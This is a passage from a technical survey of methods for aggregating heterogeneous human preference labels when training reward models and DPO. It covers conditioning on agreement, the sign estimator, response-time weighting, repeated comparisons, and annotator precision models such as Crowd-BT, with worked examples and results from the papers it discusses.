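This equation must hold for every population with the average $\theta$. If $\theta = 1$, for example, the two types could have differences of 1 and 1, 3 and −1, or 10 and −8. The unanimous terms are the same for all of these populations, but $e^{a}$ and $e^{-a}$ change in ways that can't offset each other, so the equation can hold for every population only if $g_{10} = g_{01} = 0$. Disagreements then have no influence on the model, because their loss has zero slope. The same reasoning applies to any larger number of types.

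Disagreements still contain information despite the theorem, because an analyst who fits a separate reward for each type can use every label. In the example, type 1's choice rate gives a difference of 3 and type 2's gives −1, so the average is 1. Where it is feasible, Shirali and colleagues recommend fitting the personal rewards, averaging them, relabeling the data with the average, and then training the language model on the new labels. The extra work is fitting a reward model for every type.

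### How well conditioning on agreement works

Shirali and colleagues first tried their loss in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three types of user each wanted a response at a different position: 10 steps behind the prompt, at the prompt, or 10 steps ahead of it. The average reward favoured responses near the two outer positions, but direct preference optimization favoured the middle. The method used a large dataset and discarded the disagreements. Training only on the unanimous labels largely recovered the right answer, with small deviations that the team attributed to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

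Conditioning on agreement also produced the four-point gain for reward models in the team's Llama-3-8B test, which simulated three types of annotator. For direct preference optimization, agreement with the average reward rose by a similar amount, from 67.4% to 71.7%. Agreement improved in all five repetitions of each experiment, but the gains ranged from 1.9 to 6.6 points for reward models and from 1.0 to 8.7 points for direct preference optimization.

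This test leaves out the method's main drawback, the loss of pairs on which annotators disagree. When the simulated annotators disagreed, the team drew new answers from them until they reached a consensus, so both models trained on all 160,800 pairs. Real annotators can't be resampled this way because they would remember their earlier answers.

The unanimous labels were also less noisy. If the average reward difference is 1, three types who agree choose the better response $\sigma(3) = 95\%$ of the time. A single annotator chooses it at most 73% of the time, even if everyone shares the same taste. Some of the four-point gain may therefore come from cleaner labels rather than from removing the bias of pooling. Each consensus also took at least three simulated labels, while the pooled model got one per pair. With the same budget, a developer could have collected ordinary labels on at least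 three times as many pairs, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

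## Estimating the average reward without modelling each annotator

Anonymous single labels don't determine the average reward, and conditioning on agreement needs a label from every type of annotator on every pair. Four other methods have weaker requirements, and none of them fits a separate reward for each annotator. The sign estimator works with ordinary anonymous labels but assumes that tastes are symmetric. The other three each need one kind of extra data: the time each annotator took to answer, a second label from the same person, or several answers to the same comparison.

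### Assuming symmetric tastes

If people's reward differences are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority chooses the response with the higher average reward. Aouad and colleagues build the sign estimator on this fact, and the proof is short. Write annotator $s$'s reward difference as $\bar\Delta + e_s$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average and $e_s$ is the personal deviation. If the average difference were $t$, the share choosing the first response would be

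$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma(t + e_s)\big],$$

which rises with $t$. Symmetry means that $e_s$ and $-e_s$ have the same distribution. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1-\sigma(z)$,

$$g(0) = \mathbb{E}_s[\sigma(e_s)] = \mathbb{E}_s[\sigma(-e_s)] = 1 - g(0),$$

so $g(0) = \tfrac12$. The share choosing the first response is therefore above one half exactly when $\bar\Delta$ is positive. For example, two equal camps with reward differences of 5 and −3 have an average of 1, and 52% of annotators choose the first response.

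Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry assumption for each response separately. This is slightly too weak, because the proof requires the differences between responses' rewards to be symmetric. The three annotators who produced a cycle earlier, with rewards of (4, 2, 0), (0, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 4), satisfy the assumption as stated, since each response has rewards of 0, 2 and 4, which are symmetric around 2. But the differences between A and B are 2, −4 and 2, which are not symmetric, and A beats B 59% of the time although their average rewards are equal.

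The pooled model can rank responses wrongly even when tastes are symmetric, because it fits one reward to many pairs at once. Suppose half the annotators give two features weights of 2 and −1, and the other half give them 0 and 1, so the average weights are 1 and 0. With independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the pooled fit gives the second feature about 0.23 times the weight of the first, because the second group has weaker preferences and so more influence on the fit. If the first response in a pair has 0.1 more of the first feature and 1 less of the second, its average reward is 0.1 higher and 51.9% of annotators choose it, but the pooled model ranks it lower.

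The sign estimator avoids this by changing the loss. With $c = 1$ if the annotator chose the first response and $c = -1$ otherwise, it minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[c \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\Big].$$

The method searches for the reward that agrees with the most labels. Ordinary training penalises a wrong prediction more when the model was confident, whereas this loss penalises all wrong predictions equally. On any given pair, a reward agrees with the most labels if it ranks the majority's choice higher. Under symmetry, the average reward does this on every pair, so it minimises the loss.

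The method ranks responses by average reward but does not recover the reward's scale. For rewards built from features, it finds the direction of the average weights but not their length, provided that the feature differences vary enough. The length matters little because a developer can compensate by adjusting the penalty weight $\tau$. For other rewards, the ranking can be correct while the spacing between responses is wrong, which changes how often the trained model writes each one.

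The method needs a lot of data. The angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for ordinary logistic regression. Suppose the estimated direction is off by a small angle $a$. It then misranks a share of pairs proportional to $a$, and the vote on those pairs is nearly tied, with a margin also proportional to $a$. The expected loss therefore rises by only about $a^2$, while the sampling noise in that rise is about $\sqrt{a/n}$. The two are equal when $a \approx n^{-1/3}$, and smaller errors can't be distinguished from noise. This rate is still much better than that of methods that allow any distribution of tastes. Their error shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$ with $k$ features, so with ten features, halving it takes about a thousand times as many labels.

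Econometricians have studied similar estimators since Charles Manski's work in 1975. Kallus (2025) draws on this literature in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* to train language models without assuming the logistic curve. The method still assumes that all annotators share a single reward, so it addresses errors in the assumed noise distribution but not differences in taste.

The sign loss is computationally intractable to minimise exactly in general, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Aouad and colleagues replace the sign with a smooth curve, $2\sigma(\lambda z) - 1$, and make it steeper during training. Replacing the sign loss with the usual logistic loss would bring back the pooled model.

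The researchers tested the estimator on 200 "digital twins". Each twin was GPT-4o-mini prompted with a summary of one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The model estimated how likely that person would be to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted 2,880 feature weights to each twin, took the mean of all 200 sets as the truth, and drew anonymous labels from the twins. With about 200,000 labels, the angular error was 63.2 degrees for the pooled model and 41.6 for the sign estimator. The pooled model ranked 11.6% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8.2% for the sign estimator. The paper describes this as a 40% reduction, but these figures give 29%.

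An error of 41.6 degrees is large, since 90 degrees would mean the two directions were unrelated. The much lower share of misranked pairs suggests that real responses seldom differ in the directions the fit gets wrong. The twins were also fairly alike, with two of them differing by about 10 percentage points on a typical question. When the team multiplied the variance of the twins' tastes by 12, the pooled model misranked 18.2% of pairs and the sign estimator 11.2%. Nothing in the setup forced these tastes to be symmetric, so the method can help when the symmetry assumption fails.

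The sign estimator doesn't help when tastes are badly skewed. In the earlier example, where 70% of people value an option at +1 and 30% at −5, it favors the option because 51% of people choose it, which is the same mistake the pooled model makes. A common reason to worry about pooling is that a small group may object strongly, and the symmetry assumption excludes that case.

### Timing each answer

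People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better to them and slowly when the options are close. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. While someone compares two responses, noisy evidence builds up from zero, drifting at a rate equal to the reward difference $\Delta$. The person chooses the first response if the evidence reaches a boundary $b$, and the second if it reaches $-b$ first. A higher boundary represents more caution, because it takes longer to reach but makes mistakes rarer. The model gives

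$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(2b\Delta), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{\Delta}\tanh(b\Delta),$$

where $T$ is the response time. An analyst who ignores the times is left with the Bradley-Terry model. For $b = \tfrac12$, in arbitrary units of time:

| Reward difference | Chooses the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.099 |
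| 10 | 99.995% | 0.050 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 0.025 |

When the reward difference grows from 5 to 20, the choice rate barely changes, but the average response time falls by three quarters. Response times therefore provide information about the strength of a preference that is missing from the choices.

For a single person, the two formulas combine into $\Delta = b\,\mathbb{E}[Z]/\mathbb{E}[T]$, where $Z$ is 1 if the person chooses the first response and −1 if they choose the second. This ratio doesn't give the average $\Delta$ for a mixed population. In the 70/30 population, it gives +0.07, but the average is −0.8.

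Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by giving each answer a weight that depends on its time:

$$w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge 0}\big(c_k^2/t - 1\big)\,e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}{\sum_{k\ge 0}(-1)^k c_k\, e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)\,b.$$

They prove that this is the only smooth function that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[Z\,w_b(T)] = \Delta$ for every reward difference $\Delta$ a person might have. The average of $Z\,w_b(T)$ over many people is therefore the average reward difference, however tastes are distributed and even if each person answers only once.

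For fast answers, the weight $w_b(t)$ is close to $b/t - 1/b$. With $b = \tfrac12$, it is 8.0 at a time of 0.05, 3.0 at 0.1, 0.31 at 0.25, and 0.008 at 0.5. In the 70/30 population, the people who object take 0.099 on average to answer and the rest take 0.231, so the objections receive more weight and the estimate is −0.8. For rewards built from features, the analyst can estimate the average feature weights with an ordinary linear regression of $Z\,w_b(T)$ on the feature differences.

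The analyst also has to estimate the boundary $b$. Echenique and colleagues use the fact that, for large $\lambda$, the average of $e^{-\lambda T}$ shrinks like $e^{-b\sqrt{2\lambda}}$ whatever the mix of tastes. When $\lambda$ is large, this average depends mostly on the fastest answers, so the estimate of $b$ converges slowly. Combining two values, $\lambda$ and $4\lambda$, cancels the largest part of the error.

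This assumes that annotators share one boundary. If they differ in caution, and therefore in precision, the estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population, so the least cautious annotators determine the weights for everyone. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating separate boundaries for groups the developer can observe, such as users of different annotation interfaces.

A test of the method used 13,793 timed choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The aim was to recover the direction of the average of 98 Bradley-Terry fits, one per person, from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the pooled model, or an angular error of about 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. The improvement is consistent,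 but the problem has only two features and the pooled model was already close.

### Reading time and distraction

Choosing between two sums of money takes almost no reading, but someone comparing two long chatbot answers may read for a minute and decide in a few seconds, so most of the recorded time has nothing to do with preference. If the analyst knew $b$ but ignored this delay, a delay of 1 in the table's units, added to every recorded time, would push $w_b$ almost to zero for everyone.

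Echenique and colleagues show how to use a third value of $\lambda$ to estimate and subtract a delay that is the same for every answer. They leave randomly varying delays for future work, but reading time varies with the text and the reader. For long responses, they suggest adding a feature to the reward. This doesn't seem to address the problem, because a feature changes which response an annotator appears to prefer, while a long text slows the annotator down whichever they prefer.

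Distracted annotators answer slowly, which makes them look indifferent. If distraction is unrelated to taste, it shrinks all the estimated rewards by a similar proportion and does little harm to the ranking. But careful readers also answer slowly, and they may be the people who like detailed answers, in which case the method would give their taste too little weight. Annotators who click without reading answer very fast, so they appear to have intense preferences. Their random clicks cancel on average, but with weights of 8 or more they add much more noise than they would to ordinary labels.

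A developer could reduce these problems by timing annotators from when they report having finished reading, though some will have decided by then. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models don't include response times, so nobody has yet tested the method on such data.

Response times may also help predict the choices of someone whose labels were not in the training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a transformer a few examples of a new person's choices and has it predict the next one without retraining. The paper's theory covers a simple transformer that multiplies each example's feature difference by the choice (±1), averages the results, and applies a fixed matrix. This average levels off as preferences get stronger, so no single matrix suits everyone. Replacing the choice with the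 ratio of average choice to average response time prevents this.

They call adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible, which is too strong. The proof applies to that simple architecture, and logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough varied choices. The experiments with a larger model, GPT-2, are more informative:

| Accuracy of GPT-2 | Choices only | Choices and times |
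|---|---|---|
| Simulated people like those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated people unlike those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, familiar participants | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, new participants | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The food data come from 42 people, and the last two rows use 16 examples. With four examples, the gain for new participants was only 2.4 points. The method also averages choices and times over people it assumes share a taste, so a group with mixed tastes could produce the same misleading ratio as the 70/30 population.

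### Linking two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues propose a first-order correction to direct preference optimization that needs only pairs of labels from the same person. The pooled model treats the average choice probability as if it were $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Expanding $\sigma$ around the average reward difference gives a closer approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[\sigma(\Delta_s)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\Delta_s).$$

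When $\bar\Delta$ is positive, $\sigma''(\bar\Delta)$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the choice rate towards 50%. An analyst who knows the variance can use the corrected formula to attribute part of the closeness of a vote to disagreement and infer a larger average difference.

Anonymous labels can't supply the variance, but linked ones can. Let $p_s = \sigma(\Delta_s)$ be annotator $s$'s chance of choosing the first response. Shirali and colleagues' joint model of one person's answers, queried with the same comparison twice, gives estimates of $\mathbb{E}[p_s^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[p_s(1-p_s)]$, which add up to $\mathbb{E}[p_s]$. The variance of $p_s$ follows, and it equals a quarter of the persistent disagreement $V$. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve turns it into a variance of rewards:

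$$\mathrm{Var}_s(\Delta_s) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_s^2] - \mathbb{E}[p_s]^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

Both steps are approximations that work best when people disagree mildly. In each row below, two equal camps have an average reward difference of 1:

| The camps' reward differences | True choice rate | Without correction | With correction | True variance | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
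| 1.5 and 0.5 | 72.0% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 and −1 | 61.1% | 73.1% | 59.4% | 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 and −3 | 52.0% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 16 | 5.8 |

The correction removes most of the error in every row, but in the last row it predicts that the response with the higher average reward loses the vote.

In Shirali and colleagues' circle simulation, standard direct preference optimization wrongly favoured the middle position. With the correction at its theoretical strength, the trained model favoured the outer positions, as the average reward does. A stronger correction than the theory recommends brought it even closer to the best model, but in practice a developer would have to tune that strength without knowing the right answer. The team's larger experiments with Llama-3-8B tested conditioning on agreement, so there is no comparable evidence for the correction in a language model.

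### Asking the same question several times

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, turn repeated answers to the same comparison into an estimate of the average reward. They start from the power series for the logarithm, which expresses a person's reward difference as

$$\Delta_s = \log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p_s^k - (1-p_s)^k}{k}.$$

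The term $p_s^k$ is the chance that the person chooses the first response $k$ times in a row. With $m$ independent answers, an analyst can estimate the first $m$ terms without bias. If the first response wins $W$ of the $m$ answers, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_s = H_W - H_{m-W}, \qquad H_j = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1j, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

The sums $H_j$ are the harmonic numbers. For three wins in four,

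$$\hat\Delta_s = \big(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\big) - 1 = 0.83,$$

whereas the ordinary log-odds would be $\log 3 = 1.10$. Four wins in four give 2.08, where the ordinary log-odds would be infinite. For someone whose true reward difference is 1, the harmonic estimate averages 0.89 with four answers and 0.99 with ten.

The method resolves the earlier 20/80 population, in which anonymous labels split evenly although the first response's average reward is 0.115 higher. Averaging the harmonic estimates over a very large number of people gives:

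| Answers per person | Estimated average difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.079 |
| Unlimited | 0.115 |

With enough people, three answers from each are enough to get the sign right. With four answers from each, the estimate of 0.020 would be two standard errors above zero in a sample of about 14,000 people.

The number of answers needed from each person grows only with $\log(1/\text{gap})$, where the gap is the smallest difference in average reward that the developer wants to detect. The estimator's bias is the part of the series after term $m$. If nobody's choice probability exceeds $p_{\max}$, each further answer multiplies the bound on this bias by at most $p_{\max}$. Halving the gap therefore requires a fixed number of extra answers per person. The number of people must also grow, roughly in proportion to $1/\text{gap}^2$.

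The constant multiplying the logarithm is large when preferences are strong. Under this bound, each halving of the gap requires about 2 extra answers if the largest reward difference in the population is 1 (so that $p_{\max} = 73\%$), about 14 if it is 3, and about 103 if it is 5.

A more obvious approach is much worse. An analyst could estimate each person's reward difference by maximum likelihood, restrict it to the allowed range, and average the results. If someone's true difference is at the top of the range, the estimate cannot be too high, so it is biased downward, and the bias shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person. That number must therefore grow as one over the gap squared, so halving the gap requires four times as many answers.

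Any method needs a number of answers per person that grows at least as fast as $\log(1/\text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between the two responses' average rewards. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations whose choice probabilities have the same first $m$ moments, although a different response has the higher average reward in each. With $m$ answers per person, the data have the same distribution in both populations, so no method can tell them apart. The gap in this construction shrinks exponentially with $m$, which gives the logarithmic bound.

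In another version of the method, each person answers a random number of times, usually only once or twice, and the analyst gives the later terms more weight to make up for how rarely they appear. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, the average was between 1 and 2.24 answers per person, though a few people had to answer many more times.

Aiyer and Shao also built a simulation from votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two chatbots. They sorted the prompts into 30 clusters, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each, and generated repeated answers from the fitted models. When they changed the mix of prompts to make the problem harder, the obvious approach needed many more repeats, while the harmonic estimator and the random version were barely affected. The simulated voters answered independently each time, but real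 people may not. If everyone repeats their first answer, each person's estimate is $H_m$ or $-H_m$, and the average shows only which response most people chose. In the 20/80 population, the average would stay at zero for any number of repeats.

Existing data contain few repeats of any kind. Arena's January 2024 dataset has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or about 2.7 each. Even if every user had cast all their votes on a single comparison, the average would be below the three answers needed in the 20/80 population.

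## Modelling annotators who differ in reliability

Because repeated answers are rare, researchers who suspect that some annotators are careless usually rely on ordinary labels with annotator IDs. They assume that all annotators share one reward, give each annotator a separate precision, and estimate the reward and precisions together. The fit gives more weight to annotators who agree with the emerging consensus. This works well against careless clicking but can fail badly when annotators want different things.

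### How precision changes a label's weight

Annotator $s$ chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)$, where $\beta_s$ is the annotator's precision and $\Delta$ is the shared reward difference. At $\Delta = 1$, this probability is 88% for an annotator with precision 2 and 62% for one with precision 0.5.

The slope of a label's log-likelihood with respect to the chosen response's reward advantage is $\beta_s$ times one minus the probability of that choice. If both annotators pick the worse response, the slope is $2 \times 0.88 = 1.76$ for the first and $0.5 \times 0.62 = 0.31$ for the second. The precise annotator's unexpected label therefore has almost six times as much influence on the estimate.

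Statisticians measure how much a label reveals about $\Delta$ on average with the Fisher information,

$$I_s(\Delta) = \beta_s^2\,\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)\big[1-\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)\big].$$

The information in one label is 0.42 for the precise annotator and 0.059 for the other, so one label from the first is as informative as about seven from the second. This ratio depends on the reward difference between the two responses. It is 16 when the responses are equally good, but when the difference is 3, the less precise annotator's label is almost four times as informative as the precise annotator's. The precise annotator picks the better response 99.8% of the time on such a pair, so the label reveals little about how much better that response is.

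If half the annotators have precision 2 and half have 0.5, and $\Delta$ is small, the pooled model needs about 36% more labels than a model that knows the precisions. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*. If the precisions differ and annotators share one underlying scale of quality, then with enough data, estimating the precisions gives strictly less variable rewards than ignoring them.

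### Estimating rewards and precisions together

A typical algorithm alternates between the two sets of unknowns:

1. Give every annotator the same precision and fit the rewards.
2. Hold the rewards fixed and fit each annotator's precision. This is a logistic regression with one predictor, the reward difference, and no intercept.
3. Hold the precisions fixed and refit the rewards, multiplying each reward difference by the annotator's precision.
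4. Rescale everything, then repeat from step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

Shejole and colleagues replace the logistic likelihood with a quadratic approximation in each round, so that steps 2 and 3 have exact solutions. If $d_i$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the new precision is

$$\beta_s^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{\tanh(\beta_s d_i/2)}{2\beta_s d_i}.$$

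Suppose an annotator judges ten pairs, each with a reward difference of 1, and picks the better response eight times. Then $\sum_i d_i = 8 - 2 = 6$. If the precision starts at 0.8, successive updates give 1.26, 1.36 and 1.38 and converge to 1.39, the log-odds of 80%.

Shejole and colleagues rescale the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a root-mean-square of 1, then adjust the precisions so that the choice probabilities stay the same. Xie and colleagues can instead fix the average precision at 1.

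If precisions can be negative, reversing the sign of every reward and every precision also leaves the likelihood unchanged. The labels alone therefore can't rule out that the ranking is reversed and most annotators are adversaries. Shejole and colleagues start every annotator at 0.8, which amounts to assuming that most people answer honestly.

An annotator who misread the instructions and picked the worse response each time would have a negative precision. Their labels are as informative as anyone else's, and the model uses them in reverse. Labels from an annotator with zero precision give the model no information. Xie and colleagues allow only positive precisions, so their model can't reverse an annotator's labels.

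The joint likelihood can have several peaks. Shejole and colleagues prove that their algorithm raises the likelihood in every round and settles at a stationary point, which may not be the best one. Another theorem bounds how far each round's update can be from the best one, but its conditions are unrealistic. The theorem covers only rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, for which even an ideal annotator picks the better response at most 55% of the time, and it requires the number of comparisons to grow in proportion to the number of annotators times the number of items. In the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons.

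### Different models of a mistake

An older model, Crowd-BT, treats unreliability differently. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each annotator a quality $q_s$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_s(y_1 \succ y_2) = q_s\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_s)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The annotator forms a Bradley-Terry judgement and then reports the opposite with probability $1-q_s$, where $q_s$ is the annotator's quality. An annotator with a quality of 0.8 has the same choice probabilities as one who reports their judgement 60% of the time and chooses at random the other 40%.

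*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) uses a precision instead, with either Gumbel or Gaussian noise. Gumbel noise gives the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(\beta_s\Delta)$, and Gaussian noise gives $\Phi(\beta_s\Delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The table shows how often an annotator picks the better response under each model, with parameters chosen to match at a reward difference of 1:

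| Reward difference | Crowd-BT, quality 0.8 | Bradley-Terry, precision 0.57 | Thurstone, precision 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 86% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| 10 | 80% | 99.7% | 99.98% |

The two precision models are almost the same. Crowd-BT differs from them on easy questions, where it still gives the annotator a one-in-five chance of being wrong. It therefore suits an annotator who clicks without reading, while a precision model suits one who reads everything but struggles with close calls. Including some very easy comparisons would help a developer tell which kind of annotator they have.

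### How much precision models help

Shejole and colleagues tested these models on two datasets with known answers. Workers judged which of two faces belonged to the older person in one dataset, and which of two passages was harder to read in the other. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the fitted rewards put in the correct order.

| | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
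| Annotators | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Pooled model | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Shejole and colleagues' algorithm | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gain is only 0.2 points for faces and at most 2 points for passages. The gain on faces may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps. The new algorithm's main advantage on faces is speed, as it took 7 seconds compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

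Xie and colleagues also used the reading data and measured Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. Their three precision models scored between 0.368 and 0.375, Crowd-BT 0.354, and the pooled model 0.340. Crowd-BT did better than the precision models in one paper and worse in the other, so it isn't clear from this dataset which is better. The pooled model did worse in both papers.

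The differences were much larger when Shejole and colleagues added fake annotators to the face data. These annotators clicked at random, always chose the same side, or gave the opposite of the right answer. As their share rose to 44% of all annotators, the pooled model's ranking became much worse, while the precision models were affected least.

Precision models can also be less accurate than the pooled model. This happened in simulations with no adversaries and few labels per annotator, because estimating hundreds of precisions from a handful of labels each adds more error than it removes.

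### Adding answering habits

Neither a precision nor a Crowd-BT quality can describe someone who always clicks the left-hand response. If the order is random, that person picks the better response half the time, so both models treat them as a random clicker. Bugakova and colleagues object that this wastes whatever useful labels a partly biased annotator provides. Their factor model, the mixture introduced earlier, has the form

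$$P_s(y_1 \succ y_2) = w_s\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-w_s)\,\sigma(b_s^\top z),$$

where $w_s$ is the chance of a proper answer, $z$ lists irrelevant features such as screen position, and $b_s$ measures the annotator's reaction to them. Suppose an annotator answers properly 60% of the time and otherwise clicks the first response 95% of the time. If the two responses are equally good, a click on the first has a 44% chance of being a proper answer, and a click on the second has a 94% chance. The model can therefore learn more from clicks that go against the habit.

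Bugakova and colleagues tested this on search results. Workers compared Google's first page of results with the fifth page from Yandex, the Russian search company that ran the labelling platform. Google should have won easily, but some workers recognised Yandex's design and favoured it. As the team added fake workers who always clicked left, only the factor model and the pooled model consistently ranked Google ahead. In a second test, half the fake workers favoured the left and half favoured Yandex. Crowd-BT was more stable than the factor model in this test, although Crowd-BT has no term for either bias.

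Another approach assumes that most people have no position habit. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, use a linear model in which an answer equals the reward difference plus a personal habit $h_s$ plus noise. They look for a solution in which most of the $h_s$ are exactly zero. One way to find such a solution is to add a penalty proportional to $\sum_s |h_s|$, so that a habit enters the model only if it improves the fit enough. Weakening the penalty adds more habits to the model, some of them spurious.

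To decide where to stop, the team gives each annotator's habit term a decoy with the same statistical structure but no real effect. A true habit should enter the model before its decoy, so the number of decoys that enter first indicates how many flagged annotators are false alarms. In simulations with 100 unbiased and 50 biased annotators and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the method found at least 48 of the biased annotators on average, and the actual false-alarm rate was 10% to 13%.

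On a real dataset of age comparisons, the model flagged 17 people. One had clicked left 63 times and right 0 times, a habit that is obvious from the counts alone. Another had clicked left 32 times and right 48 times, a split that could easily happen by chance. The model can detect a habit in the second case because it also considers which face should have won each comparison.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), a study of ambiguous psychiatric decisions, includes both a habit $h_s$ and a precision $\beta_s$ for each annotator in the model $\sigma(\beta_s\Delta + h_s)$. Eight clinicians rated possible answers from 0 to 100, and the team converted the ratings into pairwise preferences. The answer preferred by the question's author always ranked in the top three of five when the model included these personal terms, but sometimes ranked last in the pooled model.

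### Annotators with few labels

An annotator who gets three out of three right has an infinite estimated precision. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a plausible value. If precisions have mean $\bar\beta$ and variance $\tau^2$ across annotators, and an individual estimate $\hat\beta_s$ has sampling variance $V_s$, the shrunken estimate is

$$\omega_s\hat\beta_s + (1-\omega_s)\bar\beta, \qquad \omega_s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_s}.$$

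Suppose precisions average 1 with variance 0.25, and an annotator's precision, estimated from their labels alone, is 2. If every reward difference is about 1, $V_s$ is roughly $5/n$ for $n$ labels. The shrunken estimate is then about 1.5 with 19 labels, the median in PRISM, and about 1.8 with 67, the median in Community Alignment.

PEBS, Raj's method for PRISM's slider scores, applies this formula to each person's multiplier and offset. Fitting each person separately cut the prediction error by 7.02% compared with the pooled fit, and adding shrinkage increased the reduction to 8.58%. Much of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information, so that part must have come from the offsets, which cancel in a comparison.

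PEBS therefore calibrates ratings rather than estimating precision from pairwise choices. However, the multipliers play the same role as precisions when Raj uses them to predict held-out pairs. They lowered average log-loss by 5.7%, but the improvement came from a minority of users, and log-loss on the median pair hardly changed.

When data are scarce, the estimates depend on the value they are shrunk towards. Shejole and colleagues shrink precisions towards 0, so they treat an unknown annotator as someone who clicks at random until there is evidence otherwise. For the earlier annotator who got eight out of ten right, their default setting lowers the estimate from 1.39 to 0.90. Lamparth and colleagues shrink towards 1, which treats an unknown annotator like everyone else. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on recognising emotions, uses a reliability prior with a mean of 0.83. It also cautions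 that a fitted reliability is an estimate within the model, not a measured accuracy.

### Comparing two different models

Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, who have no particular reason to answer carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should usually prefer the stronger model's response, while someone clicking at random will choose it half the time. If the stronger model wins with probability $p$ when people pay attention, a user with attentiveness $\rho_s$ chooses it with probability

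$$\tfrac12 + \rho_s\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

This is the Crowd-BT formula with $\rho_s = 2q_s - 1$, averaged over prompts. The method needs only a count of how often each user picks each model, not the text of the prompts or responses.

It estimates attentiveness with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates how likely each user is to be attentive, given the current estimate of how attentiveness varies across users, and the second updates that estimate. For example, suppose $p = 0.74$, 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98, and the rest have 0.2. The attentive users choose the stronger model 74% of the time, and the others choose it 55% of the time. A user who chooses it in 32 out of 50 comparisons has a 76% chance of being attentive, but one who chooses it in 28 has only a 10% chance.

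Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, removed the 20% who seemed least attentive, and trained a language model on the remaining labels. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting point:

| Models compared | $p$ | All users | Filtered users | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
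| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

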